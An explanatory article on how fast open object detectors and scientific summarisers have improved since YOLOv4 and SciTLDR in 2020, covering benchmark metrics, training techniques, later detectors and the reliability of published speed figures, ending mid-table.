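# Forecasting the pace of cheap, open-source capability gains in computer vision and language tools

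## What did YOLOv4 and SciTLDR show in 2020, and what was predicted from them?

Object detection and text summarisation are long-standing tasks in artificial intelligence. An object detector draws a box around each thing it recognises in an image and labels it with a name and a confidence (dog, 90%; bicycle, 75%). A summariser turns a long text into a short one that keeps the main point. The leading programs for both tasks are neural networks. Their behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training process sets by working through examples.

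In April 2020 two groups of researchers gave away new work on these tasks. Bochkovskiy, Wang and Liao (2020), in *YOLOv4*, published a detector fast enough for live video, along with its code. It was the fourth in a line whose name stands for "You Only Look Once". Cachola, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *TLDR*, published SciTLDR, a collection of one- or two-sentence summaries of research papers for training and testing summarisers. ("TLDR" is internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read".)

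Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, covered both papers in *Import AI 196*, the May 2020 issue of his newsletter on AI research. In the item on YOLOv4, he set out to explain "why we can't stop the march of progress here". Joseph Redmon, who created YOLO, had given up computer vision research over its military uses and its effects on privacy, but a better YOLO came out anyway. Clark thought this showed "the inherent inevitability of certain kinds of technical progress" and raised the question of how much any individual researcher can do to change a field's course.

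SciTLDR impressed Clark less. He fed the abstract, introduction and conclusion of three papers into its public demo. It summarised a paper on bias in diagnosing eye disease as a garbled phrase that he found useless, and a survey of a language-understanding test as little more than the survey's own title, rearranged. The best of the three outputs, for a paper on a set of benchmarks, broke off mid-phrase. Clark still expected decent summarisers for a range of sciences "within a couple of years", or by about mid-2022.

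The second prediction is more useful because it has a date and could have turned out wrong. The remark about inevitability has no date or number, so it would have to be made more specific before evidence could contradict it.

### How the scores work

The standard accuracy score for detectors is average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100. It usually refers to results on COCO, a public set of photographs in which people have marked 80 kinds of object. AP depends on which predicted boxes count as correct. *Designing Object Detection Models for TinyML* (2025), a survey of detectors for very small chips, gives the usual rule that a box is correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box is above a chosen threshold. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together.

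Suppose a photo shows two dogs, each filling a box 100 pixels wide, and the detector reports three dogs. Its most confident box fits the first dog almost perfectly. Its second is around a cushion. Its third is on the second dog but 20 pixels too far to the right, which gives an IoU of 80/120, or 0.67. With a threshold of 0.5, the first and third boxes are correct. The boxes are counted in order of confidence. After the first box, precision (the share of reported boxes that are correct) is 100% and recall (the share of real dogs found) is 50%. After all three, precision is 67% and recall is 100%. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, which is 83 in this example. *Benchmarking pig detection and tracking under diverse and challenging conditions* (2025) explains AP in detail.

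If the pass mark rises to 0.7, the third box fails and the score drops to 50. Under the COCO rules, the score is the average over ten pass marks from 0.50 to 0.95, which is just over 63 for the two dogs. The published figure is the average of these scores over all kinds of object. A detector can therefore find every object and name it correctly, but still lose a good deal of AP because its boxes are loose.

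Redmon and Farhadi (2018), in *YOLOv3*, asked why a score should put so much weight on tight boxes, citing earlier research in which people struggled to tell an IoU of 0.3 from one of 0.5. They argued that a wrong label is a much more obvious error than a box that is slightly off. Their point is still fair, although they admitted that they were partly defending their own detector, which did well at the lenient IoU threshold and poorly at the strict ones.

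Speed is measured by latency, the time a model takes to process one input. *FlyPose* (2026), a paper on recognising human poses from the air, defines it as the time for a single pass through the network with one image at a time. Redmon and Farhadi's detector took 51 milliseconds per image at its largest setting, or about 20 images a second. Latency depends on the hardware, so a figure means little unless the machine is named. With the same input size, YOLOv4 handles 23 frames a second on an older generation of Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that usually run neural networks) and 33 on the next.

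Reported speeds may not be comparable even when they come from the same type of machine. *RF-DETR* (2025), which introduces a more recent detector, notes that two papers reported latencies 25% apart for the same model. It attributes such gaps to GPUs overheating and slowing down during a test. Pausing for a fifth of a second between images removes most of the problem.

Summaries are harder to score, since a paper has no single correct summary. The usual measure is ROUGE, from Chin-Yew Lin's *ROUGE* (2004), which counts the words and word sequences that a machine's summary shares with one written by a person. If the human summary is "a model trained on scientific text" and the machine's is "a language model for scientific text", four of the six words match, for a ROUGE-1 score of 67. Only one of the five pairs of adjacent words matches ("scientific text"), for a ROUGE-2 score of 20. The summary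 "a model never trained on scientific text" would score much higher on both counts, even though it would be wrong.

People's summaries of the same paper don't match each other closely either. Cachola and colleagues compared summaries that authors wrote of their own papers with summaries that annotators drew from the peer reviews. Both kinds were valid, but their ROUGE-1 overlap was only 27.4, so a score of 100 is not a sensible target. Once summarisers become reasonably good, they will be hard to tell apart by ROUGE, and someone will have to read the summaries and check them against the papers.

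### Ten points, not ten per cent

Clark reported that YOLOv4 was around 10% more accurate than YOLOv3 and about 12% faster. He took both numbers from a figure caption in the YOLOv4 paper, and the caption is misleading. The speed gain is a percentage. The accuracy gain is in AP points. Bochkovskiy and colleagues give the full results further on, for the older generation of GPUs:

| Detector | Input size (pixels) | Frames per second | AP | AP at pass mark 0.50 | AP at pass mark 0.75 |
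|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 416 | 35 | 31.0 | 55.3 | 32.3 |
| YOLOv3 | 608 | 20 | 33.0 | 57.9 | 34.4 |
| YOLOv3-SPP | 608 | 20 | 36.2 | 60.6 | 38.2 |
| YOLOv4 | 416 | 38 | 41.2 | 62.8 | 44.3 |
| YOLOv4 | 608 | 23 | 43.5 | 65.7 | 47.3 |

At the larger input size, AP rose from YOLOv3's 33.0 to 43.5, a gain of 10.5 points, or about a third. If "10% better" is read as a relative gain, it implies an AP of about 36, which the intermediate version YOLOv3-SPP had already reached.

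The table also shows that someone running YOLOv3 at its most accurate setting could switch to YOLOv4 at the smaller input size, nearly double the frame rate on the same hardware, and still score eight points higher. Clark's summary that object recognition had become "cheaper, easier, and better" holds up well, and the gain was larger than the figures he gave.

Against YOLOv3-SPP, arguably the fairer baseline, YOLOv4's gain shrinks to 7.3 points, a relative improvement of about a fifth. Compared with plain YOLOv3, AP rose by 7.8 points at the lenient overlap threshold of 0.50 and by 12.9 points at the stricter 0.75. Much of the progress was therefore in drawing tighter boxes, which matters more for guiding a robot arm than for counting cars.

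The speed gain is less reliable. The YOLOv3 frame rates match the latencies Redmon and Farhadi reported in 2018, so they probably come from that paper rather than a new test. A difference of three frames a second between two laboratories is well within the kind of discrepancy that *RF-DETR* describes.

Detectors showed the beginning of a trend. Redmon and Farhadi list YOLOv2, from 2017, at 21.6 AP. YOLOv3 reached 33.0 in 2018 and YOLOv4 reached 43.5 in 2020, so each new version added about eleven points. Three results are a small sample, and they include only versions that someone thought worth publishing, but they all use the same metric.

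Unlike YOLOv4, SciTLDR had no earlier version to compare it with, so it doesn't show a free tool getting better, though people often cite the two together as if it did. Cachola and colleagues introduced a new task, a new dataset (3,935 summaries of 3,229 AI-related papers) and a new way of training a model on it. Their method beat other summarisers of the day, but a comparison at a single moment gives only a starting point for measuring progress. Clark based his forecast about summaries on his general sense of how fast the field was moving, and it can only be judged by what happened afterwards.

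### Open source and open weights

Clark called YOLOv4 open source, a term people in AI use loosely. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition for software, considers an AI system open source only if anyone is free to use, study, modify and share it. To make that possible, its developers must release the weights, the full code for training and running it, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled outsider to build a close copy.

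An open-weight model comes with the weights and sometimes nothing more. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) compares what people can do with open-weight and closed models. With the weights alone, people can run a model on their own machines, pay only for hardware and electricity, and adapt it with their own data. But they can't inspect how its developers trained it or trace a strange answer back to the training data. With a closed model, they can do none of this and depend on whatever service the owner sells.

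Everyday usage falls between the two. Most developers call a model open source if its code and weights are public under a licence that allows reuse and modification, whether or not the data is public. YOLOv4 fits that description, and other researchers can also obtain the image collections it was trained on.

This difference matters for the forecast because open weights can spread a capability widely without giving outsiders much help in improving it. A shop or a police force can use a good detector with only the weights and something to run them on, but an outsider who wants to build a better one also needs the code and the training recipe. Bochkovskiy and colleagues had both from YOLOv3. They worked in Darknet, Redmon's free software, and kept the part of YOLOv3 that outputs the boxes.

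### Three claims in one prediction

Clark wrote in the item's headline that YOLOv4 "gives everyone better open source object detection". The headline and the line about the march of progress together contain three claims, any of which could be true without the others: the gains will continue, they are hard to slow, and they put capabilities in many hands.

The easiest prediction to check is that the gains will continue. For detectors, it would be supported if AP kept rising at a fixed latency on a named machine, or if a fixed AP kept getting cheaper to reach. It would be undermined if neither measure improved, if higher scores came only from larger models on more expensive hardware, or if scores rose on COCO but not on other photographs. New releases alone are weak evidence. Developers were still improving the YOLO line six years later, but one of the advances in *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026),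 a new training algorithm, added 0.4 points, and it takes a long series of measurements to tell whether steps of that size add up to the old pace. For summaries, the test is whether, by Clark's deadline of mid-2022, a scientist outside computer science could get a one-sentence summary that was correct and worth reading.

Continued gains are weak evidence that progress is hard to slow, though people often infer one from the other, because gains would also continue if nobody with much power tried to stop them. YOLOv4 is decent evidence for a narrower claim, that one person's departure doesn't end a line of work whose code is already public. Redmon and Farhadi had said themselves that YOLOv3 was mostly "good ideas from other people", and other people continued the work. Clark made roughly this narrow claim, writing of "certain kinds" of progress and of individual researchers. The broad claim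 also covers companies, governments and chip suppliers, and we can learn almost nothing about those from one resignation. Cases where a powerful actor withheld work or restricted access and the trend continued anyway would support the broad claim, while a single clear case of a restriction that delayed a capability by years would count heavily against it.

Clark had already argued in *ImportAI* 88, in 2018, that YOLO gave hobbyists object detectors close to the state of the art with very little computing power, and that bad actors would use them too. The 2020 issue gave the example of Skylark Labs, a startup that was flying drones over Punjab, India, to spot people breaking social-distancing rules.

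But the same issue opened with a contest in analysing city traffic video. More than 300 teams took part, and Baidu, one of China's largest technology companies, won three of the four tracks, two of them with university partners. Every entrant could use free detectors, so something else, perhaps staff, data or computing power, probably set Baidu apart. "Many hands" can therefore mean that many people can run a decent detector, or that many people can match the leaders. Falling prices and a wide range of actual users would support the first claim. Supporting the second would require evidence that free models quickly catch up with the best closed ones and that the gap isn't growing. The second claim would be wrong if each gain in efficiency helped the richest developers at least as much as everyone else.

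## How did YOLOv4 become more accurate without needing costlier hardware?

Most of YOLOv4's extra accuracy came from changes to how the network was trained. Developers train a detector once and then run it many times, so a better training method can raise accuracy without slowing the finished program. The rest came from a better network layout and a few extra parts that add little computation. Bochkovskiy and colleagues invented few of these changes. They tested combinations of published ideas on single graphics cards and kept the ones that worked together.

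### From photo to boxes

An image passes through YOLOv4 in three stages, known as the backbone, the neck and the head.

The backbone is a stack of convolutional layers that turns pixels into features. Each layer slides small filters over its input and records how strongly each spot matches each filter, producing grids of numbers called feature maps. Early maps are fine grids that respond to edges and textures, while later ones are coarser and respond to whole objects or large parts of them.

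YOLOv4's backbone, CSPDarknet53, is YOLOv3's backbone modified with a method from *CSPNet* (Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2019). The method splits the feature map at the start of each stage, sends one part through the stage's layers, and rejoins it with the other part at the end, so the layers process less data. In the paper's image classification tests, this cut computation by 10% to 20% with no loss of accuracy.

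A network that needs less computation can still run more slowly. Bochkovskiy and colleagues considered a backbone called EfficientNet-B3, which needs 11 billion operations per image, compared with 52 billion for CSPDarknet53. Yet on the same consumer graphics card, EfficientNet-B3 processed 26 frames a second and CSPDarknet53 processed 66. A GPU is fast only when it can do many operations at once, and some network designs leave much of the chip idle. The team therefore prioritized measured speed over operation count.

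The neck combines feature maps of different sizes. Its first part, spatial pyramid pooling (SPP), works on the coarsest map. For each cell, it takes the strongest responses within windows 1, 5, 9 and 13 cells wide. With a 608-pixel input, the coarsest map is 19 cells wide, so the largest window covers about two-thirds of the picture's width. SPP had already raised YOLOv3's AP by 2.7 points at the lenient overlap threshold of 0.50, with 0.5% more computation.

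The other part of the neck comes from *Path Aggregation Network for Instance Segmentation* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2018), a paper on tracing the outlines of objects. YOLOv3 already passed information from coarse maps, which help identify an object, to fine maps, which help locate it. Liu and colleagues added a route of fewer than ten layers back from fine to coarse. Without it, details about edges had to travel through more than 100 layers of the backbone to reach the coarsest map.

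YOLOv4 reuses the head from YOLOv3, the part of the network that outputs the boxes. The head works on three grids, with cells 8, 16 and 32 pixels wide, and makes three predictions per cell. Each prediction starts from a preset box shape called an anchor and consists of 85 numbers: four for the box's position and size, one for the confidence that it contains an object, and one for each of COCO's 80 kinds of object. A 608×608-pixel image produces 22,743 candidate boxes. A final filter removes the weak ones and any that largely duplicate a more confident box.

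### Free gains from training

Bochkovskiy and colleagues call changes that affect only training a "bag of freebies." The developer does the extra work, and users get a more accurate detector at the same speed.

One of YOLOv4's training techniques, Mosaic, was the idea of Glenn Jocher, who worked on a free version of YOLOv3. The training program crops four photos and tiles them into a single picture. It moves the labelled boxes along with their photos and trims any that cross the edge of a tile. The network sees objects outside their usual surroundings, so it can't rely as heavily on context, such as water around a boat, to identify them. Each picture also contains a more varied sample of the training data, which helps when memory is limited.

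YOLOv4 also changed the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. For boxes, YOLOv3 used the squared errors in position and size. That treats a box as four unrelated numbers, although AP depends on how well the whole box overlaps the true one. An alternative is 1 − IoU, but this equals 1 whenever two boxes don't touch, whether they are ten pixels apart or 500, so it doesn't indicate which way to move the predicted box.

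Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Distance-IoU Loss*, fixed this with a formula called Complete IoU, or CIoU:

loss = 1 − IoU + d²/c² + αv

Here d is the distance between the centres of the two boxes, and c is the diagonal of the smallest box that would contain both. The last term penalises a difference in shape, meaning the ratio of width to height. It uses v = (4/π²) × (arctan(W/H) − arctan(w/h))², where W and H are the width and height of the true box, and w and h are those of the predicted box. The weight α is v / (1 − IoU + v), which shrinks when the overlap is poor, so that training improves overlap before shape.

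Suppose a dog's true box is 100 pixels square, and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The IoU is 0.67, d²/c² is 400/24,400, and v is zero because the shapes match, so the loss is 0.35. If the predicted box is 200 pixels off, the boxes no longer overlap and the loss is 1.40. At 300 pixels it is 1.53. Because the loss falls as the box gets closer, training can correct the box's position even when the two don't overlap.

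Zheng and colleagues trained YOLOv3 on PASCAL VOC, an older photo dataset, and got 49.2 AP with the CIoU loss and 46.6 with the plain IoU loss. The gain was much smaller with a different detector on COCO (37.9 to 38.7), and accuracy on small objects fell slightly.

In YOLOv4's tests, CIoU did no better than GIoU, an earlier overlap-based formula. Both reached 42.4 AP in the best setup, compared with 40.3 for squared error. The benefit therefore seems to come from training on overlap, and the choice of formula seems to matter less. Nearly all of the gain came from tighter boxes, as AP rose by 2.8 points at the strict threshold of 0.75 but by only 0.4 at 0.50.

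The team also used a genetic algorithm to tune the training settings, such as the learning rate (how far the weights move at each step). The algorithm tries random variations, keeps the best and varies those again.

### Ideas that only work together

To find out what each change was worth, Bochkovskiy and colleagues ran ablations, which are tests that add or remove parts of a system and compare the results. These runs all used the same network, with a backbone called CSPResNeXt50 and 512-pixel images:

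| Changes to training | AP |
|---|---|
| None | 38.0 |
| Mosaic | 39.1 |
| Settings from the genetic algorithm | 38.9 |
| Smoothly falling learning rate | 38.7 |
| Normalisation across mini-batches | 38.4 |
| Grid fix | 37.7 |
| Several anchors per object | 36.9 |
| Dynamic mini-batch size | 35.3 |
| Label smoothing | 33.0 |
| Mosaic, genetic settings, refitted anchors and CIoU | 36.1 |
| The same four, plus the grid fix and several anchors per object | 42.4 |

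Half of the eight changes lowered accuracy when used alone. The worst was label smoothing, which trains a network to assign slightly less than full probability to the right answer. It reduced the detector's accuracy by five points, although it had slightly improved image classification with the same backbone.

The grid fix corrects YOLOv3's formula, which made it hard to place the centre of a box on the edge of a grid cell. By itself, the fix lowered AP by 0.3 points, and allowing several anchors per object lowered it by 1.1. But adding both to the other four changes raised AP by 6.3 points. A team that tested each change alone and kept only those that helped would have rejected both. The table has no error margins, so differences of a few tenths may be noise, and one bad training run could exaggerate even a large gap. But Long, Deng and colleagues (2020) also found in *PP-YOLO* that tricks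 interact, and that some help alone but not in combination.

The effects of add-ons to the network were just as unpredictable. Bochkovskiy and colleagues use "bag of specials" for parts that slow the finished detector slightly but should make it much more accurate. These include SPP and an attention module called SAM, which learns to strengthen some points in a feature map and weaken others. SAM raised AP from 42.4 to 42.7. A module called RFB had raised an older detector's score by 5.7 points at the lenient threshold, but it lowered YOLOv4's AP to 41.8. Adding a method for estimating the uncertainty of each box to the version with SAM reduced its AP to 41.6.

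Mish, also in this group, is an activation function, a formula that a network applies to the output of its filters. The common choice, ReLU, turns every negative number into zero. Misra's *Mish* (2019) proposed x × tanh(ln(1 + eˣ)), a smooth curve that lets small negative values through (−1 becomes about −0.30) and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. Pretraining CSPDarknet53 with Mish on a classification task raised the detector's AP from 42.4 to 43.0. The same step did not improve AP with CSPResNeXt50, even though CSPResNeXt50 was the better classifier, so the team chose CSPDarknet53 for the final version.

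These results allow a rough breakdown of YOLOv4's lead over YOLOv3-SPP, the stronger version of its predecessor:

| Step | AP afterwards | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3-SPP | 36.2 | – |
| New backbone and neck | 38.0 | 1.8 |
| Training changes | 42.4 | 4.4 |
| Final backbone, prepared with Mish | 43.0 | 0.6 |
| Larger input images (512 to 608 pixels) | 43.5 | 0.5 |

Training accounts for about 60% of YOLOv4's gain over YOLOv3-SPP, though the split is approximate because the parts interact and YOLOv3-SPP was already using the larger images. YOLOv4's lead over plain YOLOv3 is larger because it also includes the gain that YOLOv3-SPP had already made.

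Even YOLOv3-SPP may be too weak a baseline. Long and colleagues retrained the plain YOLOv3 network with their own software and a method that blends pairs of training images, and it scored 38.9. They tested on a different set of COCO photos, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. But better training alone would probably have given YOLOv3 some of the accuracy that YOLOv4 gained.

### Training on one graphics card

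A detector that runs on cheap hardware may still be expensive to train, usually because training needs a lot of memory. Training programs feed images to a network in small groups called mini-batches, and batch normalisation rescales the numbers inside the network using the average and spread of the current group. With 32 images, these are decent estimates for the whole training set, but with two they are very noisy. *Cross-Iteration Batch Normalization* (Yao, Cao and colleagues, 2020) reports that an image classifier's accuracy was 70.2% with 32 images per GPU and 55.9% with two.

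This problem affects detectors more because they need large images, and only a few fit on a GPU at once. Well-funded laboratories could solve it by buying more GPUs. *MegDet* (Peng, Xiao and colleagues, 2017), from the Chinese computer vision company Megvii, calculated the averages across several GPUs at once. Its detector scored 31.5 AP when it normalised over two images, 34.9 over four, 35.9 over eight and 37.0 over 16. With 128 GPUs, training took about four hours.

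Bochkovskiy and colleagues ruled that method out because they wanted anyone with one ordinary graphics card to be able to repeat their work. They used Mosaic, which fits content from up to 16 images into a mini-batch of four. They also adapted the method of Yao and colleagues, who pooled averages from several recent training steps and corrected for changes in the network's weights between them. YOLOv4 trains in batches of 64 images, split into mini-batches of four or eight, and updates its weights only after the whole batch. Because the weights stay fixed within a batch, pooling averages only across its mini-batches gives steadier estimates without a correction.

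Without the training changes and add-ons, cutting the mini-batch from eight images to four lowered AP from 38.4 to 37.1. With them, the same cut lowered AP only from 41.7 to 41.6. The team concluded that training no longer required expensive GPUs.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the tricks. The runs that used them also had a different backbone and smaller images, either of which might have contributed to the improvement. The team tried only two mini-batch sizes, and the results don't separate the effects of Mosaic and the pooled averages. But someone who wants to train a detector doesn't need to know which change was responsible. The full recipe reached 41.6 AP with four images at a time on one card, and the team put the memory requirement at 8 to 16 gigabytes, which gaming cards of the day could meet.

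Two members of the team, Wang and Liao, later made the bolder claim in *YOLOv1 to YOLOv10* (2024) that YOLOv4 had shown how to use one GPU to match detectors trained on more than 128. That is fair for some detectors but not for the most accurate ones. YOLOv4's main rival was a family of detectors described in *EfficientDet* (2019), most of which trained on 32 cores of Google's specialised AI chips. One of them tied with YOLOv4 at 43.0 AP but ran at half the speed, 42 frames a second against 83 on the same type of GPU. A larger, slower one scored 51.5, well above YOLOv4's best. One GPU was enough to train the best fast detector, but setting the accuracy record still took a lot of hardware.

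Repeating the recipe also takes far less computing than finding it did. The paper's results cover nearly 30 trained detectors, a series of classifiers and the genetic search. Each run needed only one GPU, but a hobbyist with a single card would have needed a long time to do them all.

### Other people's ideas

YOLOv4's techniques came from many places. CIoU came mainly from Tianjin University, and the return route in the neck came from researchers at universities and companies in Hong Kong and mainland China. Misra, who wrote the Mish paper alone, was at KIIT, a university in Bhubaneswar, India. Jocher contributed Mosaic, the genetic search and the grid fix. The YOLOv4 team added, among other things, a training method that alters an image to hide an object from the network, then trains the network to find it anyway. Their largest contribution was testing which ideas worked together, since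 nobody could have predicted that from the separate papers.

Other groups could do this kind of work too. In July 2020, three months after YOLOv4, Long and colleagues at Baidu published a detector that also started from YOLOv3 and added existing tricks. They called their paper a recipe and said they weren't trying to propose a new kind of detector. *A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision* (2023) notes that most of their tricks were different from YOLOv4's. Their detector reached 45.2 AP at 73 frames a second, while YOLOv4 reached 43.5 AP at 62 frames a second on the same type of GPU.

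Baidu's team used more hardware for training. Their largest improvement, 2.3 points, came from a step that included tripling the mini-batch to 192 images, spread over eight GPUs. Their result therefore doesn't show that one GPU is enough, but it does make YOLOv4's success look less like luck. By 2020, enough good ideas had been published that two teams could choose mostly different ones and both end up well ahead of YOLOv3.

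## Have open detectors kept improving at a steady rate since 2020?

Open detectors have improved a great deal since YOLOv4, but in bursts. Between early 2023 and late 2024, the best ones gained about eight AP points while running at roughly the same speed. Over the next year, only the smaller models clearly improved. COCO scores also overstate the progress, because part of it disappears on other photographs.

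### The record since YOLOv4

Most developers now publish each detector in several sizes, from nano to extra large, so users can trade accuracy for speed. The table lists the medium size or its nearest equivalent for every detector except YOLOv4.

| Detector | Published | Machine | Latency (ms) | AP | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv4 | April 2020 | Nvidia V100 | 16 | 43.5 | – |
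| YOLOv8 | January 2023 | Nvidia T4 | 5.4 | 47.3 | 25.9 |
| RT-DETR | 2024 | Nvidia T4 | 4.4 | 49.0 | 36.0 |
| YOLO11 | 2024 | Nvidia T4 | 5.1 | 48.3 | 20.1 |
| LW-DETR | June 2024 | Nvidia T4 | 4.4 | 52.6 | 28.2 |
| D-FINE | October 2024 | Nvidia T4 | 5.4 | 55.0 | 19.2 |
| RF-DETR | November 2025 | Nvidia T4 | 4.4 | 54.7 | 33.7 |
| YOLO26 | January 2026 | Nvidia T4 | 4.7 | 52.5 | 20.4 |
| YOLO27 (preliminary) | Not yet released | Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 | 1.4 | 55.8 | 22.8 |

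Glenn Jocher's company, Ultralytics, makes YOLOv8, YOLO11 and YOLO26. In late November 2026 it was still finishing YOLO27 and had set no launch date. Roboflow, a competitor, developed RF-DETR with a researcher and a professor at Carnegie Mellon University.

RF-DETR 2XL, the largest RF-DETR model that runs in real time, scored 60.1 AP at 17.2 ms per image. It was the first real-time detector to score above 60, if real time means 40 ms or less per image. The nano version scored 48.0 AP at 2.3 ms. It is 4.5 points more accurate than YOLOv4 and about seven times faster on a less powerful GPU, although newer software accounts for some of the speedup.

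Anyone can download the released models, but the licences differ. YOLO26 is released under AGPL-3.0, which requires people who build on it to publish their own code unless they buy a commercial licence. Roboflow offers the nano to large versions of RF-DETR under Apache 2.0, which has no such requirement. Those versions do not include the 2XL model that passed 60 AP.

### Published speeds don't line up

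The T4 figures from YOLOv8 to RF-DETR are comparable only because *RF-DETR* reran all those models. The published latencies were unreliable partly because GPUs overheated. Developers of YOLO models also often leave out the time needed to remove duplicate boxes, and many papers report the speed of a network that calculates with 16-bit numbers alongside the accuracy of a more precise 32-bit version.

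Ultralytics lists YOLOv8 medium at 50.2 AP and 5.9 ms. The RF-DETR team measured 49.3 AP at 14.8 ms with 32-bit numbers and 47.3 AP at 5.4 ms with 16-bit numbers, but could not get the higher accuracy and the faster speed together. YOLO11 medium fell from a published 51.5 AP to 48.3 in the team's tests. The team suspects that Ultralytics scores its models with a different duplicate filter from the one the models use in practice. D-FINE fell from 55.1 AP to 0.5 when the team first converted it to 16-bit numbers, and changing one export setting restored it to 55.0.

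These are one company's measurements of a competitor's products, so they should be read with some caution, but the competitor's comparisons have problems too. *Ultralytics YOLO26* lists the extra-large D-FINE at 55.8 AP, while the RF-DETR team measured 59.3. *Ultralytics YOLO26* probably lists the weaker of D-FINE's two versions. The better one is first trained on Objects365, a large collection of labelled photos, and YOLO26 had that extra training as well. The extra-large YOLO26 (56.9 AP at 11.8 ms) is less accurate than the better D-FINE, which is 15 months older and about equally fast.

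### Removing the duplicate filter

The YOLOv4 team kept its earlier approach in YOLOv7, calling it a "trainable bag-of-freebies". Later detectors changed more of the design, starting with how they handle duplicate detections.

YOLOv4 removes duplicate boxes with a filter called non-maximum suppression (NMS). NMS adds processing time that varies with the number of boxes, and it runs poorly on some chips. It can also delete the box around a real object that is close to another.

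YOLOv10 showed how a YOLO detector could work without the NMS filter, and YOLO26 uses the same idea. During training, the network has two heads. One learns from up to ten candidate positions for each object, which gives it many examples but produces duplicates. The other can match only one prediction to each object, so it learns to avoid duplicates. Both heads train the same backbone, and the user can then run the second head without NMS.

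YOLO26 puts 80% of the training weight on the first head at the start and 90% on the second by the end. The small model scored 46.7 AP with this schedule and 46.4 with equal weights throughout. The head without NMS still scores 0.6 to 0.8 points lower than the head with NMS, which the current *Ultralytics YOLO26* documentation lists as the default.

YOLO26 also simplifies box prediction by estimating the distance to each side of a box directly. Its predecessors assigned probabilities to 16 possible distances and took the weighted average. In YOLO11 nano, this change alone removes 12% of the weights and 20% of the operations. It lowered the small model's score by 0.6 AP points, but three other changes made up the loss. One of them fixed a flaw that could leave objects less than eight pixels wide out of training.

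### Transformers and borrowed parts

DETR (2020) avoided duplicates in another way. It uses a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, in which each part of the input can draw information from every other part. The detector has a fixed number of "queries", often 300, and each can output one object. Training matches every real object to exactly one query and teaches the other queries to output nothing. DETR doesn't need preset box shapes or NMS.

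Early versions were accurate but too slow for live video. Baidu's RT-DETR and then LW-DETR made the approach fast enough, and D-FINE improved on RT-DETR by refining how it places boxes. RF-DETR started from LW-DETR, and its authors measured what each of their changes contributed:

| Step | AP afterwards | Latency (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| LW-DETR medium | 52.6 | 4.4 |
| Gentler training settings | 51.6 | 4.4 |
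| DINOv2 backbone | 53.6 | 4.7 |
| More training on Objects365 | 54.3 | 4.7 |
| Architecture search during training | 54.6 | 4.7 |
| Final choice of layout | 54.6 | 4.4 |

The largest gain, two points, came from using DINOv2, an image model that Meta had already trained on a huge number of photos without human labels. DINOv2 had learned general visual features before the RF-DETR team trained it to draw boxes around objects. The gentler settings were worth their initial drawback because they helped preserve those features.

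Architecture search automates choices that engineers used to make by hand. The team built one network with several adjustable features, including the sizes of the input image and of the patches the transformer cuts it into. Each training step used a random combination of settings. After training, the team tested 6,468 combinations and looked for the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on both accuracy and latency. That took about 10,000 GPU-hours.

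Most users don't need to repeat the search. The layouts chosen for COCO also worked well on the 100 other datasets the team tried, and a new search for each dataset added only 0.1 points for the nano model and 0.7 for the small one.

YOLO26 uses a training method borrowed from language models. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), moves the network's weights at each step in the direction that reduces errors, usually averaged over recent steps. For a block of weights, these averages form a grid of numbers in which a few patterns may dominate. Muon, a newer method, rescales the grid so that all its patterns have similar strength, and the network also learns from the weaker ones. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used Muon to train its language model Kimi K2.

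YOLO26 combines the optimizers Muon and SGD in roughly equal parts. The benefit is modest, with the small model reaching 47.4 AP after 500 passes through the training photos, compared with 47.0 after 600 passes with SGD alone.

### A rate for ordinary processors

Many cameras and small computers have no GPU, so speed on a general-purpose processor (CPU) matters for cheap uses. Ultralytics' *YOLO26 vs YOLOv8* reports that YOLOv8 nano, released in January 2023, took 80.4 ms per image on a CPU, while YOLO26 nano, released in January 2026, took 38.9 ms.

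The newer model is 2.07 times as fast, taking 38.9 ms instead of 80.4 ms. Over three years, that is an increase by a factor of about 1.27 a year, which would double speed in just under three years. Accuracy rose from 37.3 AP to 40.1. Ultralytics lists a higher score, 40.9, beside the 38.9 ms, but that score is for the head with NMS, while the time is for the head without it.

The pace was fairly even across the three years. *Ultralytics YOLO26* reports that YOLO26 nano runs up to 43% faster than YOLO11 nano on a CPU. If that means 1.43 times as many images per second, YOLO11 took about 56 ms, and each of the two releases contributed roughly half of the total speed-up.

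Speed improved less at other sizes, rising by a factor of 1.14 a year for the small model, 1.02 for the medium and 1.09 for the large. The extra-large model became about 10% slower, from 479 ms to 526 ms, while its AP rose from 53.9 to 56.9. But YOLO26 large, at 54.4 AP and 286 ms, is more accurate than the old extra-large model and takes 60% of the time. At that level of accuracy, speed rose by a factor of about 1.19 a year.

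These rates depend on the developer's own tests. Ultralytics lists a 2 GHz Intel Xeon as the processor for YOLO26 but doesn't name one for YOLOv8 in its comparison. If the chips were different, the rates are wrong. The real speed-up is larger than these rates suggest if the YOLOv8 times leave out NMS.

NMS may also explain why the nano model appears to get slower on the T4 GPU, from 1.5 ms to 1.7 ms in Ultralytics' figures. *RF-DETR* measured YOLOv8 nano at 2.1 ms, and from that starting point the nano model would have become faster.

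Operation counts don't depend on the machine, so they allow a rough comparison between YOLOv4 and YOLO26 nano. YOLOv4's backbone needs 52 billion operations for a 512-pixel image, or about 34 billion at 416 pixels, the size at which it scored 41.2 AP. The whole of YOLO26 nano needs 5.5 billion and scores 40.9 with NMS, though the two scores come from different sets of COCO photos. The number of operations needed for about 41 AP fell at least sixfold in under six years, or by a factor of about 1.4 a year. The actual drop is larger, because this calculation leaves out YOLOv4's neck and head.

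### Results on 100 other datasets

COCO has been the main test for detectors for over a decade, and developers choose the training schedule, image distortions and many other settings to raise their COCO scores. Most then report their final results on the same validation photos they used to make those choices, so the results may overstate how well the detectors work on new photos.

To see how much this matters, the *RF-DETR* team also trained and tested detectors on Roboflow100-VL, a collection of 100 varied datasets with separate photos for the final test. These are the average scores for medium-sized models:

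| Detector | AP on COCO | AP on the 100 datasets |
|---|---|---|
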